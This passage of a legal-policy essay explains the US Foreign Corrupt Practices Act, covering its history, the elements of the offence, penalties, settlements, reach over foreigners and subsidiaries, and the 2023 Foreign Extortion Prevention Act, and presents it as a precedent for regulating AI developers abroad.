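# Foreign Corrupt Practices Act enforcement as a precedent for regulating AI developers' work abroad

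## The 1977 scandal and what the law forbids

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) is a United States law that makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. Most of the conduct it forbids takes place where American police cannot search offices or arrest anyone, so its record is evidence on whether a state can make its firms obey a rule outside its borders. Governments that regulate AI developers face the same question, because a company can train a model in a data centre on another continent.

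Koehler (2012), in *The Story of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, describes the Act as the first law in the world on how a country's businesses deal with foreign officials in foreign markets.

### How the payments came to light

The scandal behind the Act began in the United States in 1973, when the special prosecutor investigating Watergate (the break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters and its aftermath) charged several companies and executives with illegally giving corporate money to political campaigns. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell their investors, then investigated how those companies had hidden the money. The SEC's 1976 report to the Senate, *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices*, described falsified accounts and secret "slush funds" kept outside the normal books. Some of the money in those funds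 had gone to foreign officials.

By May 1976 the SEC had sued fourteen companies. All of them accepted court orders against future violations without admitting or denying the allegations. In thirteen cases the order also required the company to form a committee of independent directors, who investigated the company and reported their findings. The agency soon concluded that lawsuits alone would not be enough for a problem of this size and invited other companies to come forward.

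A company that joined the voluntary programme first had people uninvolved in the payments investigate the previous five years. Its board then issued a policy against such payments, and the company filed a public report of the material facts. It also had to open the investigators' papers to the SEC's enforcement staff. The public report could usually be general, and the SEC seldom insisted that it name the officials who took the money. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) calls the scheme an amnesty, which slightly overstates the protection, since the SEC told companies that taking part made a lawsuit less likely but did not rule one out.

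By the spring of 1976, 95 companies had made disclosures, and 50 of them had volunteered that they had paid foreign officials. When the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance opened its hearings the following year, it counted about 200 companies and more than $300 million in payments. In its later report on the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives (1977) counted more than 400 companies, more than 117 of them in the Fortune 500, and payments "well in excess of $300 million." These figures are based on what companies admitted, and they mix illegal payments with "questionable" ones. The number of companies doubled while the dollar total hardly changed, perhaps because the companies that disclosed later had paid less, or because nobody had updated the total.

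Lockheed, the largest American defence contractor, caused the most damage. It disclosed more than $100 million in payments to officials, including Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and the Japanese prime minister Kakuei Tanaka. The US government had recently helped save the company from bankruptcy with a $250 million loan. Brewster argues from the hearings that Frank Church and William Proxmire, the senators who led the campaign for a law, saw the payments mainly as a Cold War problem. Each revelation embarrassed a friendly government and supported the Soviet account of how capitalism worked. Foreigners held the United States responsible for what American companies did, so Congress had its own reason to regulate their conduct abroad.

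Business leaders already disagreed about whether a ban would make American firms lose business. Gulf Oil's chief executive, Bob Dorsey, told Church's subcommittee about bribes in Korea, Italy and Bolivia and then asked Congress to outlaw the practice, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. Other executives made a similar case, arguing that managers could more easily refuse demands for money if paying was a crime at home. The National Association of Manufacturers disagreed. Nineteen of the companies that confessed had said that stopping the payments would make no material difference to their revenue or business, but they were writing for their shareholders and had good reason to reassure them. Some also reported sales of more than 100 times the payments connected with them, and the SEC could not tell how much of that business they would have won honestly.

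The House approved the final text of the bill by 349 to 0 on 7 December 1977, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 699*, an online record of congressional votes. President Carter signed it on 19 December and called bribery "ethically repugnant and competitively unnecessary". Prosecutors then made little use of the Act for two decades.

### What counts as a bribe

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers* contains the version of the offence that applies to listed companies, and neighbouring sections extend it to other firms and people. Prosecutors have to establish these elements:

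- The payer is someone the Act covers: broadly, an American company or citizen, a foreign company with securities registered in the United States, or a foreigner who acts on American soil.
- The payer gives, offers, promises or authorises money or "anything of value".
- The money is meant for a foreign official, a foreign political party or a candidate for office, whether it goes directly or through a go-between.
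- The payer acts "corruptly", which means with the intent that the recipient misuse an official position.
- The purpose is to obtain or keep business.

*A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, which the Justice Department and the SEC published in a second edition in 2020, explains how the two agencies interpret these terms. The guide is not legally binding, though much of it is based on court rulings.

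The offence is complete once someone makes a corrupt offer, even if no official receives anything. A New York property broker promised a middleman $2.5 million to pass on to an official of a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund, and paid $500,000 up front. The middleman did not know the official and kept the money, but the broker was still convicted.

A company also cannot protect itself by hiring an agent and asking no questions. Under the statute, a person "knows" that a go-between will pass money to an official if he is aware of a high probability that this will happen, unless he actually believes it will not. In 2009 a jury convicted a businessman of conspiring to bribe officials in Azerbaijan over the privatisation of the state oil company. He had known his partner's reputation, worried aloud on a conference call about whether bribes were being paid, and set up companies to shield himself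 from liability. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

The term "foreign official" is broad and includes employees of companies that a government controls. Haiti's state telephone company, 97% government-owned, clearly qualified. Prosecutors also applied the term to employees of a Malaysian telephone company in which the finance ministry held only 43%, because the ministry could veto all major spending and most senior officers were political appointees. The term "business" is also broad. In *United States v. Kay* (2004), a federal appeals court held that bribes to lower customs duties and sales taxes can count, because a company that pays less tax gains an advantage over its competitors.

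The Act makes an exception for payments that speed up "routine governmental action", such as processing visas, delivering mail or supplying power and water. In the guide's example, a company pays an official a small sum to have the electricity turned on at its factory abroad. That might be lawful, because the official has no real decision to make. If the factory lacks a valid operating permit and the company pays an inspector to ignore the fact, the payment is a bribe, because it buys the inspector's decision.

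An exempt payment can closely resemble an illegal one. The statute lists obtaining permits as a routine action, so a payment to speed up a permit that the company qualifies for may be exempt, while a payment to avoid the permit requirement is a crime. The exemption depends on the payment's purpose, so even a small payment can be illegal. One Oklahoma company's subsidiary got into trouble over about $7,000 paid to Venezuelan customs officials, who let through equipment that broke local rules and skipped a full inspection. Recording a payment as a "facilitating payment" does not make it exempt, and even a true facilitating payment may be illegal in the country where it is made.

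Congress added two defences in 1988, which the defendant has to prove. The first applies if the *written* law of the official's country allows the payment, which it almost never does. The defendant in the Azerbaijan case argued that local law excused anyone who reported having paid a bribe, but the court held that forgiving a bribe did not make it legal. The second protects reasonable and genuine spending on showing a product or carrying out a contract, such as an official's flight to visit a plant, but not a trip that is mainly a holiday.

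A company unsure whether a specific planned transaction would break the law can ask the Attorney General, who must by statute answer within 30 days. If the answer is favourable, a court will presume that the company complied, though prosecutors can rebut that presumption.

The Act punishes those who bribe foreign officials but not the officials themselves. Since July 2024, a separate statute has made it a crime for foreign officials to demand or accept bribes from certain people and companies, according to the Justice Department's *FCPA Resource Guide* web page.

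### The accounting provisions

The second half of the Act, its accounting provisions, was a response to the slush funds. It requires issuers, the companies with securities registered in the United States or a duty to file reports with the SEC, to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls. The SEC had argued in 1976 that executives who pay bribes are unlikely to record them honestly. A company that bribes abroad will therefore usually falsify its accounts, and investigators may find a false entry easier to prove than a conversation in a foreign ministry. The provisions also cover conduct that the bribery ban does not, such as disguising payments to private customers' employees in the company's books.

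### Who enforces the Act, and the penalties

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the SEC both enforce the Act. The DOJ brings all the criminal cases, and it can bring civil bribery cases against companies and people outside the SEC's jurisdiction. The SEC brings civil cases against issuers and their officers, directors, employees and agents for bribery and accounting violations. A listed company can face cases from both agencies over the same bribe.

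The maximum criminal penalties, for each violation, are these:

| Violation | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | $2 million fine | $250,000 fine and 5 years in prison |
| Accounting provisions | $25 million fine | $5 million fine and 20 years in prison |

Falsifying the books carries a heavier maximum penalty than the bribery it conceals. An employer may not pay an individual's fine. In 1977 the maximum penalties for bribery were a $1 million fine for a company, and a $10,000 fine and five years in prison for a person.

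The Act's $2 million maximum fine is small for a large company, but a general federal statute lets a court impose up to twice what the defendant gained, if prosecutors prove the gain or the defendant admits it in a guilty plea. A company that made $100 million from a bribe could then face a fine of $200 million. Within the legal maximum, federal sentencing guidelines start from a base fine, often the gain itself, and multiply it by between 0.05 and 4. Involvement of senior managers and past misconduct raise the multiplier, while an effective compliance programme, a voluntary report to the authorities and cooperation lower it.

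Civil fines for bribery are much smaller, at $21,410 per violation when the 2020 guide appeared. Inflation adjustments have since raised the SEC's maximums, though it kept the 2025 levels for 2026 after the government cancelled that year's increase. The larger civil threat is disgorgement, which means handing over the profits from the violation. A company may also lose the right to sell to the federal government. An indictment alone can lead to suspension, so any company with large public contracts has a strong reason to settle before it is indicted.

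### How a case can end

If the two sides cannot agree, a criminal case may go to trial, where prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. One bribery scheme led to several of the alternatives to trial. A French bank and an American investment manager paid the same sales agent more than $90 million in commissions to win business from Libyan state institutions. He used part of the money to bribe senior Libyan officials, and the two firms received about $3.66 billion to manage. Together the firms paid roughly $600 million in penalties.

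A subsidiary of the bank pleaded guilty. In a guilty plea, the defendant admits the facts and the crime, and is convicted once a court accepts the plea.

The bank itself signed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Under a DPA, prosecutors file charges in court and immediately ask the judge to pause the case, typically for three years. The company admits the facts, pays a penalty, promises to cooperate and improves its compliance, sometimes under an outside monitor. If it keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charges and the company has no conviction.

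The American firm got a non-prosecution agreement. Its terms are much like those of a DPA, but prosecutors file nothing in court and only keep the right to do so. The DOJ publishes these agreements with companies on its website.

The American firm also settled with the SEC and gave up $34.5 million in profits. The SEC can ask a court for an injunction against future violations, as it did in the 1970s, or use its own administrative proceedings, which end in an agency order. A company can appeal that order to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The SEC can also sign deferred and non-prosecution agreements of its own.

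The mildest outcome is a declination, a formal decision not to prosecute. Under a policy the DOJ adopted in the years before the 2020 guide, a company usually earns one by reporting itself, cooperating fully, fixing the problem and giving up its illegal profits. Prosecutors can also decline for other reasons. In one case, an American financial institution invested in a Shanghai property venture in which a Chinese official secretly held a stake. The institution had trained the executive in charge and checked the ownership at length, but the executive, the official and a lawyer had all misled it. The DOJ and the SEC took no action against the institution, and the executive pleaded guilty.

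## Who is bound, and for acts done where

Prosecutors can reach these outcomes only if the Act applies to the company or person they want to charge. Countries usually justify applying their laws on one of two grounds. Territorial jurisdiction covers what anyone does within a country's borders, and nationality jurisdiction covers what its own citizens and companies do anywhere. The FCPA uses both and adds a third basis, the registration of securities in the United States.

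The bribery ban appears three times in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, in versions for different groups:

- Section 78dd-1 applies to issuers, whatever their nationality. A foreign company is an issuer if it lists American Depositary Receipts, certificates that stand for its shares, on a US exchange. The Justice Department and SEC counted 923 foreign companies registered with the SEC at the end of 2015.
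- Section 78dd-2 applies to domestic concerns. These are US citizens, nationals and residents, and businesses that are organised under American law or have their principal place of business in the United States.
- Section 78dd-3, which Congress added in 1998, applies to all other foreign people and companies, for what they do "while in the territory of the United States".

Each section extends to the company's officers, directors, employees and agents, and to stockholders who act on its behalf. A Brazilian engineer who works for a Texan oil company can therefore commit a crime under American law even if he has never visited the United States.

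### The link to American commerce

For a conviction under the 1977 text, a person who bribed a foreign official also had to "make use of the mails or any means or instrumentality of interstate commerce" to further the bribe. Many federal criminal statutes contain a similar phrase because the Constitution gives Congress no general power to punish crime but does let it regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries.

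Prosecutors can usually meet the requirement easily. "Interstate commerce" includes communication between a foreign country and any US state, and even a telephone call within a single state. The Justice Department and SEC say that a call, e-mail, text message or fax from, to or through the United States is enough, and so is a transfer from or to an American bank.

An American sales manager living in Jakarta could still draw cash from a local bank and hand it to a minister without violating the bribery ban, as long as he told nobody at home. A foreigner with no tie to an issuer or a domestic concern could plan a bribe in a New York hotel without violating it either.

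Congress closed both gaps in 1998. American companies had long complained that foreign rivals could bribe freely, and the US government had pressed its main trading partners to pass similar laws. Those partners agreed to do so in the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention, a treaty under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Congress amended the Act partly to bring American law into line with the treaty, as the appeals judge Gerard Lynch (2018) noted in *United States of America v. Pierucci (Hoskins)*.

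Congress wrote section 78dd-3 to cover foreigners on American soil and added a clause to each of the older sections to cover Americans abroad. American companies and nationals now break the law by committing any corrupt act outside the United States in furtherance of a bribe, "irrespective of whether" they use the mails or interstate commerce, so the manager in Jakarta would be guilty today.

The 1998 amendments also removed a limit on prosecuting foreign staff. Previously, an employee or agent of a domestic concern faced criminal penalties only if he was a US citizen, national or resident, or was otherwise subject to American jurisdiction. Congress dropped that condition, so the Brazilian engineer now risks the same prison term as his Texan colleague.

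The connection that prosecutors must prove still varies with the defendant:

| Defendant | Connection to the United States |
|---|---|
| US national, or company organised under US law | Nationality alone |
| Foreign company that is an issuer | Use of the mails or interstate commerce |
| Foreign citizen resident in the US, or foreign-incorporated company based mainly there | Use of the mails or interstate commerce |
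| Foreign officer, employee or agent of an issuer or domestic concern | Use of the mails or interstate commerce |
| Any other foreign person or company | An act while on US territory |

The "irrespective of whether" clauses apply only to a "United States person", meaning a US national or a company organised under American law. This category is narrower than "domestic concern". A company incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from California is a domestic concern but not a United States person, so prosecutors still have to show some use of interstate commerce. The gap seldom matters for bribery, because such a company could hardly pay a bribe without an e-mail or transfer that passed through California. Legislators who copied the clause for AI developers would have to decide whether a company could reduce its duties by moving its place of incorporation abroad.

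Authority over a person's conduct abroad does not give investigators access to the evidence there. In civil investigations under section 78dd-3, the Attorney General can subpoena witnesses and documents "from any place in the United States". To get papers from a foreign office, American officials usually need the company's cooperation or another government's help.

### Foreign executives: *Hoskins* and *Rafoi*

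American courts apply a statute to conduct abroad only if Congress clearly indicated that they should, partly to avoid clashes with foreign law that Congress never intended. The Supreme Court restated this presumption against extraterritoriality in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), in which investors who had bought a foreign bank's shares on a foreign exchange sued under American securities law. The FCPA overcomes the presumption, since Congress plainly meant it to apply overseas. But the Court also held in *Morrison* that a statute that applies abroad does so only as far as its terms provide, and foreign defendants have relied on that point.

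The leading case concerns Lawrence Hoskins, a British citizen who worked in Paris for Alstom, a French maker of power plants and trains. Alstom's Connecticut subsidiary wanted a $118 million contract to build a coal-fired power station at Tarahan in Indonesia. According to prosecutors, it hired two consultants to bribe Indonesian officials. One lived in Maryland and was close to a senior member of the Indonesian parliament. When officials at the state electricity company doubted that this consultant would pay them, the subsidiary cut his commission from 3 per cent of the contract to 1 per cent and gave 2 per cent to the second consultant, who was better connected.

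Hoskins was a senior vice president for Asia in an Alstom department that supported the operating companies. Prosecutors alleged that he approved the choice of consultants and authorised the payments. His formal employer was Alstom's British subsidiary, and he did not enter the United States while working on the scheme.

Prosecutors charged him in 2013 with conspiring with the Americans and helping them. That theory would have been sound under ordinary criminal law, because a person can conspire to commit a crime, or aid it, without being able to commit it himself. For example, only insiders such as a bank's officers and employees can commit the federal crime of embezzling from it, but an outside programmer who writes the code to divert the money is guilty as an accomplice. Prosecutors had used conspiracy and accomplice theories in settlements with foreign companies and individuals for years,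 according to WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Limits Government's Ability to Prosecute Foreign Persons and Companies* (2018).

In August 2018 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled that prosecutors could not use the general law of conspiracy to apply the FCPA to a foreigner who acts abroad and does not work for an American company. The court reasoned that Congress had carefully listed the people the act covers and had left such foreigners out. It also relied on the presumption against extraterritoriality, because the list marked how far Congress had extended the bribery ban overseas.

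Judge Lynch joined the panel's ruling but called it a "close and difficult case" and would probably have voted the other way had it been purely domestic. Courts make an exception to conspiracy law when Congress has deliberately left one party to a crime unpunished. The Supreme Court did so in 1932 for a woman who agreed to travel across state lines, where the statute was aimed at the man who transported her. Lynch doubted that Hoskins fitted this exception, because every bribe needs an official to take it, but few involve an executive of a foreign parent company who directs the American payer.

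The foreign setting persuaded him, since Congress had been wary of interfering with other countries and had specified where the Act applied abroad. Even so, he found the outcome "perverse", because it let prosecutors charge a junior foreign employee who passed on the money but not the executive who gave the orders from a foreign head office. He also doubted that charging Hoskins would offend anyone, because Britain and France had both signed the Anti-Bribery Convention and promised to punish the same conduct.

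Global Anticorruption Blog's *Was U.S. v. Hoskins Correctly Decided?* (2018) criticizes the ruling more directly. It argues that, on the facts alleged, an American company had bribed a foreign official, and Hoskins had conspired with its staff and instructed them. The company's crime was already complete, so the case against him did not depend on treating his own acts abroad as a separate violation. This argument has force as policy, but it would let prosecutors charge almost any foreigner who helped an American company pay a bribe, and Congress would then have had little reason to list so exactly whom the law covers.

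After the 2018 ruling, prosecutors could pursue the bribery charges only by proving that Hoskins was an agent of the American subsidiary, since the Act expressly covers agents. A jury convicted him in 2019 on all seven FCPA counts and on four of five money-laundering counts. The trial judge then overturned the FCPA convictions for lack of evidence, and the Second Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022).

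Both sides accepted the common-law definition of an agent as someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Prosecutors had evidence that Hoskins was an agent of Alstom's American subsidiary. Frédéric Pierucci, Alstom's worldwide head of boiler sales, whom the court treated as one of the subsidiary's executives, made the final decision on consultants. Hoskins asked him for the "all clear" before offering one consultant better terms, and carried out his instructions. But Pierucci could not fire, demote or reassign Hoskins or change his pay, and under Alstom's procedures the subsidiary needed Hoskins's approval for the consultants' contracts. The court concluded that the subsidiary's final say over a contract did not amount to control over Hoskins, with one of the three judges dissenting in part.

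Steptoe's *Hoskins II Second Circuit Further Muddies Co-Conspirator/Agent Liability Under FCPA* points out that the judges based their decision on the evidence and did not reject the agency theory itself. However, the theory will be hard to use in groups like Alstom, where a department at the foreign head office supervises or supports the American business, because a foreign executive above the American company in the hierarchy will seldom be under its control.

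The trial judge still sentenced Hoskins to 15 months in prison for money laundering, and the appeals court left those convictions in place. The money had gone from Connecticut to the consultant in Maryland and then to Indonesia, and the trial judge found enough evidence that Hoskins knew it would pass through the United States. The money-laundering statute has its own test for foreigners, which requires that part of the conduct take place in the United States and that the sum exceed $10,000. Prosecutors can therefore sometimes convict a foreigner over the transfer of a bribe when they cannot convict him of bribery.

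The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered the question of agency in *United States v. Rafoi* (2023). Two wealth managers, Daisy Rafoi-Bleuler, who is Swiss, and Paulo Murta, a citizen of Portugal and Switzerland, allegedly helped US-based businessmen bribe officials of Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, and hide the money. A judge in Houston had dismissed the charges, ruling that the defendants lacked sufficient ties to the United States.

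The appeals court reinstated the charges. It held that alleging the defendants acted as agents of domestic concerns was enough at such an early stage, and it left the proof for trial. It also rejected the argument that the word "agent" is too vague to give fair warning. Prosecutors also alleged that Murta attended a meeting in Miami about the scheme, which gave them a further basis for charging him.

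The two appeals courts did not squarely contradict each other, because the Second Circuit in 2022 weighed evidence after a trial, while the Fifth Circuit considered only whether the charges could proceed. *Rafoi* therefore settled little about conspirators who are nobody's agent. A federal judge in Chicago did disagree with the Second Circuit in 2019 about whether such conspirators can be charged, in the case of Dmytro Firtash, a Ukrainian businessman accused of planning to bribe Indian officials for titanium mining rights. A foreigner's exposure thus depends partly on where in the United States prosecutors bring the case.

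### E-mails and dollar transfers

Hoskins dealt with an American company, but critics of the Act's reach object more strongly to cases in which a foreign company pays a foreign official and the only connection to the United States is electronic. Banks settle dollar payments through accounts in New York, so a transfer from Frankfurt to Lagos may pass through the United States without either party thinking about it. An e-mail between two people in Paris may pass through a server in Virginia.

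The DOJ relied on links like these in several settlements. Skadden's *Second Circuit Curtails Use* (2018) called them "attenuated" and largely untested in court. One objection is that if such links are enough, section 78dd-3 is no longer limited to acts on American territory and applies to anyone who uses dollars or e-mail. Other governments could claim the same power over American companies. The companies that settled did not challenge the theory, perhaps because a trial would have cost more than the penalty, so judges have had few chances to rule on it.

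The wording of section 78dd-3 supports the critics. It applies to a foreigner who acts "while in the territory" of the United States, and a person who presses "send" in Paris is not there. In 2011 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a charge against Pankesh Patel, a British citizen who had mailed a package of documents from Britain to the United States, holding that sending something into the country was not the same as acting there.

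Prosecutors can reply that section 78dd-3 also covers a foreigner who acts in the United States through an agent, and that a bank which moves the money on his orders might count as one. That is a stretch if the bank merely processes an ordinary payment. Prosecutors have a much stronger position against issuers and domestic concerns, because the Act requires these to have used interstate commerce but not to have been in the country. In 2013 a federal judge in New York allowed the SEC to sue three Hungarian telecoms executives, whose employer had securities listed in New York, over e-mails they had sent from abroad that passed through American servers or were stored on them. The judge held that the executives did not need to know where their messages had travelled.

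The objection is therefore good against the use of section 78dd-3 but weak elsewhere. An issuer has chosen to raise money from American investors and accepted American rules in return, and in its case the e-mail is needed mainly to satisfy the Constitution.

The Justice Department and SEC illustrate jurisdiction with a much easier case. Executives of a listed American energy company and a European partner that is not an issuer meet in New York and agree to use a middleman to bribe an oil ministry. The Act covers all of them, and it reaches the European company and the middleman because they acted on American soil. Had they met in Paris, prosecutors would still have had clear jurisdiction over the American company. To reach the European one, they would have needed to show that it was the American company's agent or rely on its e-mails and transfers to establish jurisdiction.

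### Foreign subsidiaries

Large companies usually operate abroad through locally incorporated subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons. Such a subsidiary is a domestic concern only if its principal place of business is in the United States, and an issuer only if it has registered securities of its own. The bribery ban therefore does not apply directly to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even wholly owned ones.

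Congress left this gap on purpose. It considered covering foreign subsidiaries in 1977, but House and Senate negotiators cited the "jurisdictional, enforcement, and diplomatic difficulties" of doing so in their report on the final bill. The 1998 amendments did not change this. Any law that bound only American companies would raise the same issue if an AI developer trained a model through a foreign subsidiary.

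A parent company breaks the law itself if it orders, authorises or takes part in a bribe by its subsidiary. It is also liable if the subsidiary acted as its agent. To decide whether it did, the Justice Department and SEC look at the parent's control over the subsidiary, both in general and in the transaction in question. They give weight to how the two companies dealt with each other in practice as well as to the formal structure. If the subsidiary was an agent acting within its authority, the law treats its acts and knowledge as the parent's.

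In one SEC case, the president of an indirectly owned subsidiary arranged bribes through an outside agent. He reported directly to the parent's chief executive, and the parent listed him among its senior managers in its annual filings. The parent's lawyers approved the agent without documented checks and on terms that broke company policy, and one of the parent's officers approved a payment. The SEC concluded that the parent had enough knowledge and control to be liable. A parent that left the subsidiary to run itself would be much harder to charge with bribery, which gives companies some incentive to know less about what their subsidiaries do.

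A company that buys another generally takes on its liabilities, including those under the FCPA. The purchase does not create liability for acts the FCPA did not cover when they took place. If an American issuer buys a foreign firm that had no connection to the United States, the FCPA still does not cover the firm's earlier bribes, but the firm must stop paying bribes after the purchase.

### What the books must show

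The accounting provisions reduce how much a company benefits from knowing less. Section 78m(b) of Title 15 places two duties on issuers. Their books must reflect their transactions and use of assets "in reasonable detail". Their internal controls must give "reasonable assurances" that managers have authorised each transaction, that staff record it properly, that only authorised people have access to assets, and that someone regularly compares the recorded assets with the real ones.

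"Reasonable" here means the level of detail and assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. The statute sets no minimum amount, so a small false entry can violate it.

Civil liability for accounting violations does not require intent, as a federal judge in Georgia held in *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments* (1983), a case about a coin dealer with chaotic accounts and no foreign bribes. Since 1988, criminal liability has required that a person *knowingly* falsify the books, circumvent the internal controls, or fail to implement them. That prohibition begins "No person" and does not list covered groups as the bribery sections do, so the reasoning in *Hoskins* does not easily extend to it. A foreign defendant could still argue that Congress did not mean it to apply to him abroad.

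These duties matter for foreign operations because a parent combines its subsidiaries' results with its own. If a subsidiary records a bribe as a consulting fee, the false entry can end up in the parent's accounts, and the SEC can sue even if nobody at headquarters knew. To prove the bribery, investigators would have to show who the recipient was, what he was meant to do in return and what the payer intended, often with witnesses in a country whose government will not help. They can prove the false entry with the invoice and evidence that nobody did any consulting, much of which is in the company's own files.

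Alstom, a French company that had been an issuer during part of its bribery scheme, pleaded guilty in 2014 to falsifying its books and failing to maintain adequate controls, and agreed to pay about $772 million. Its American subsidiaries signed deferred prosecution agreements. Prosecutors brought no case against General Electric, which later bought Alstom's power business.

A parent has a lighter duty towards companies it does not control. Under section 78m(b)(6), an issuer that holds 50 per cent or less of the voting power in another firm must only try in good faith to use its influence to get that firm to adopt adequate controls. What counts as a reasonable effort depends on the size of the stake and on the law and business practice of the other firm's country. If the issuer can show that it did so, the law treats it as having complied, and the SEC may not argue otherwise. The rule is sensible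 for a company with a 10 per cent stake, which cannot dictate how its partner keeps accounts. It is less obviously sensible for a company with exactly half the votes, which can often block its partner's decisions.

The accounting provisions cover only companies that must file reports with the SEC. A privately owned AI developer with no such duty would still be a domestic concern bound by the anti-bribery provisions, but the FCPA would not require it to keep accurate books.

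### One bribe and four defendants

Suppose a Delaware company with shares listed in New York owns 80 per cent of a foreign subsidiary that needs a permit for a data centre. The subsidiary's managing director, a local citizen, hires a local agent for $500,000, and the agent gives $300,000 of it to the official who grants permits. An American manager, employed by the parent and posted to the subsidiary, knows where the money is going and approves the invoice. The subsidiary records the whole sum as engineering advice. Everyone involved stays abroad, the payments move between local banks in local currency, and no one at headquarters knows about the bribe.

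The American manager is in the worst position. As a US citizen he is a domestic concern in his own right, and since 1998 prosecutors have not had to show any e-mail or transfer through the United States, though he might have escaped liability under the 1977 text. If he also knew the invoice was false when he approved it, he faces a charge under the accounting provisions, which carry a longer maximum sentence than the bribery provisions.

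The parent is liable for the bribe because he approved the payment as part of his posting, and a company answers for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If the subsidiary had hired him locally, the government would have had to show that the subsidiary was the parent's agent, which would have been difficult because headquarters did not know about the bribe. The false entry would still be in the parent's consolidated accounts, so the SEC could sue the parent for that and for the weak controls that let the invoice through. If the parent owned 50 per cent of the subsidiary instead of 80, it could defend itself against the controls claim by showing that it had pressed the subsidiary in good faith to improve them.

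The managing director organised the bribe but is the hardest person to charge with it. He works for a foreign company, has not been to the United States, and is not obviously the parent's agent. Even if he were, prosecutors would also have to show some use of interstate commerce, because he is not American. One e-mail to headquarters about the agent's fee would meet that requirement. A trip to Texas to discuss the fee would make him liable under section 78dd-3 whether or not he was anyone's agent. Because of *Hoskins*, prosecutors in New York could not charge him with conspiring with the American manager to violate the bribery ban, though prosecutors in Chicago might succeed. They could also try to charge him with knowingly falsifying the books.

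The local agent took his orders from the subsidiary, so he is not an agent of any company the Act covers. On these facts, the bribery ban does not apply to him. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Rafoi* suggests that the Act could apply if the parent had hired him directly and e-mailed his instructions from the United States. If he lived in Maryland, like Alstom's first consultant, he would be a domestic concern.

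Prosecutors in the subsidiary's own country could charge everyone, the American included, if local law forbids the bribe and they were willing to act.

### The official who takes the bribe

In *United States v. Castle* (1991), the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors could not charge bribed foreign officials with conspiring to violate the FCPA. The judges reasoned that every foreign bribe needs an official to accept it, and that Congress knew this when it chose to punish only the payer. Lynch connected that choice to other countries' sovereignty, since Congress did not want foreign officials prosecuted for taking bribes in their own countries.

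Prosecutors got around the ruling by using the money-laundering laws, which they can apply to an official who moves the proceeds of an FCPA violation. Jenner & Block's *Hoskins II Foreign National Liability* includes the passage of the DOJ and SEC guide that explains this. In 2021 American authorities arrested a former Bolivian minister of government in a bribery and money-laundering case, accusing him and another former official of taking bribes from an American company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Minister of Government of Bolivia, Owner of Florida-Based Company*. An official who spent his bribe at home without sending any of it through the United States was much safer from prosecution.

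In December 2023 Congress passed the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a separate statute covering foreign officials who demand or accept bribes. Congress amended it and moved it within the criminal code in 2024. The Act applies when the bribe comes from an issuer, a domestic concern or anyone acting for either, in return for an official favour that helps a business. If the official is in the United States, the bribe can come from anyone. The maximum prison term is 15 years, three times the maximum for the person who pays, and the court can fine the official up to three times the value of the bribe (Legal 500, *DOJ Brings First-Ever Prosecution Under The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*, 2026).

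On 16 November 2026 the DOJ announced its first charges, against Ada Evila Serrano Nuñez, formerly Honduras's consul general in Atlanta, and three alleged accomplices: her two sons and a former consulate employee. Prosecutors allege that she made a Tennessee company pay cash for each client it brought to the consulate for passports and other documents. The company charged clients about $300 each to cover both its own services and the bribe. Prosecutors say the bribes totalled more than $375,000 from 2023 onwards and that most of the money went to the sons.

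The DOJ has not publicly charged the company or its staff. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement Of The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) offers several possible explanations, including that the company cooperated, that charges will follow, and that the case fell outside the administration's priorities for FCPA enforcement. It also suggests that prosecutors may have seen the cash as payment for speeding up a routine service, which the FCPA permits. The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, passed in 2023, has no matching exception, so a payment the company can legally make may still be a crime for the official to accept.

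The first case did not test the law's application overseas, because Serrano Nuñez allegedly took the money in Georgia and officers arrested her at Atlanta's airport. Congress expressly extended the offence to conduct abroad, but prosecutors would need another government to hand over a minister who stayed at home, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens.

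## Self-disclosure and negotiated settlements

American prosecutors have as much trouble getting evidence from other countries as they do getting suspects. The law firm Steptoe notes that witnesses abroad are often beyond the reach of an American grand jury's subpoena, and that many of the documents are in other languages and subject to foreign data-protection rules. A company can gather evidence more easily because it owns most of the files, employs people who can read them, and can tell a manager in another country to answer questions or lose his job.

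Companies usually have no legal duty to report their own wrongdoing to the authorities (Warin, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Reporting to the Authorities and Other Disclosure Obligations*), so the DOJ has to offer something in return. The SEC did this informally in the 1970s by telling companies that confessing made a lawsuit less likely. The DOJ's modern policy is far more specific about what a company gets.

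Prosecutors also have reasons to avoid trying companies in court. Besides threatening a company's government contracts, a prosecution can harm blameless investors and employees, as the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors notes. Trials can also fail. In 2011 a Los Angeles jury found Lindsey Manufacturing, a California maker of emergency electricity towers, guilty of bribing officials at Mexico's state power company. It was the first jury verdict against a company under the FCPA, but the judge threw it out that December because of prosecutors' misconduct. Negotiated outcomes are far more common than trials. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 74 public declinations, settlement agreements and corporate guilty pleas for all kinds of corporate crime in 2025, and 104 in 2024.

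### From a pilot to a department-wide policy

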